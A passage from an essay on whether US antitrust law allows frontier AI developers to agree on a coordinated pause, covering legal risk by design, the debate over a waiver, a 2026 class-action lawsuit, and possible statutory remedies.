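Developers that agreed on a limit could face penalties under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, notably agreements to limit output, as illegal per se and hear no justification for them. A coordinated pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

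Felstead argues that the very features that would make a pause work also help to prove that an unlawful agreement exists. They include commitment, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for defection. He ranks the designs of Alaga and Schuett, whose scheme would pause work on similar models across the industry after one fails a safety test, by their legal risk:

| Design | Risk under competition law | Hold over a developer that wants to race |
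|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | None beyond reputation |
| Each contracts separately with a shared auditor | Intermediate | Contract damages, if it has joined |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Contract penalties, if it has joined |
| A statute requires a pause | Largely disappears | Legal penalties, even for a holdout |

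Among the private designs, stronger commitments carry more legal risk. A shared auditor reduces the risk only partly, because one developer's failed test would still hold back another developer's products. The contract penalties might also be harder to enforce than they appear, since courts generally won't enforce an agreement that competition law forbids. A member that wanted to leave could itself argue that the law forbids this one.

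Conditional commitments have the same problem. A developer can lawfully announce a pause and carry it out, but saying "I'll pause if you do" invites a competitor to agree, which is legally riskier. Unconditional restraint is therefore the legally safest promise, but also the weakest against a rival that wants to race.

A developer can't count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. Engineers once defended their ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that such bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the ban as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by states that needn't follow federal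 policy.

Even a modest legal risk could prevent a deal. Suppose mutual restraint would raise each developer's payoff from 1 to 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma table, and losing a lawsuit would lower it by 10. They should sign only if the chance of losing is below 20 per cent. A developer that refuses to sign avoids this risk, so it has one more reason to stay out.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

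In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, responded within days. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express. He later compared such requests to digging a moat. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers had doubts too, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust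 Waiver*.

Other officials thought no exemption was necessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and invited frontier developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and needed no waiver for such talks.

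These people are partly talking about different activities. Sharing a warning about a dangerous fault is much safer legally than agreeing when to train or release a model. In 2014 the federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq notes that this statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace, output or release dates, and advises companies to keep making decisions independently. That is sound legal advice, but it rules out the commitment that would make a pause binding.

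On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably. They say the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to a collective decision (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

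The plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement, and the public posts are weak evidence of one. Several executives agreed that developers should slow down, but the only specific step Altman promised to match was admitting evaluators, which doesn't limit what either company sells. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, but its signatories were asking the government to act. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make companies more careful about answering one another's offers in public, and conditional promises depend on such answers.

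### Possible legal remedies

The easiest remedy is official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, as Felstead noted in March. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and some respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. New guidelines could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific arrangement before they carry it out.

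Either step would help with federal enforcement, but states and consumers could still sue. Whether such steps would be enough was still disputed in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors to debate whether joint slowdowns need special protection.

A law on joint research already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under antitrust law's rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent procedure with a time limit and regular review. Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. That would protect warnings between developers more clearly than it would protect a pause.

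Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Developers that stopped because the law required it wouldn't be conspiring. A statute would also cover a developer that had decided never to join a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei said in September that he preferred regulation to such agreements, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes. His November proposals would go some way towards such a statute by letting the government block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Ferguson's suspicion would still apply if the leading companies wrote the thresholds to suit themselves. An American statute could bind Meta as firmly as Anthropic, but a Chinese developer would remain a holdout unless its own government imposed a similar limit.
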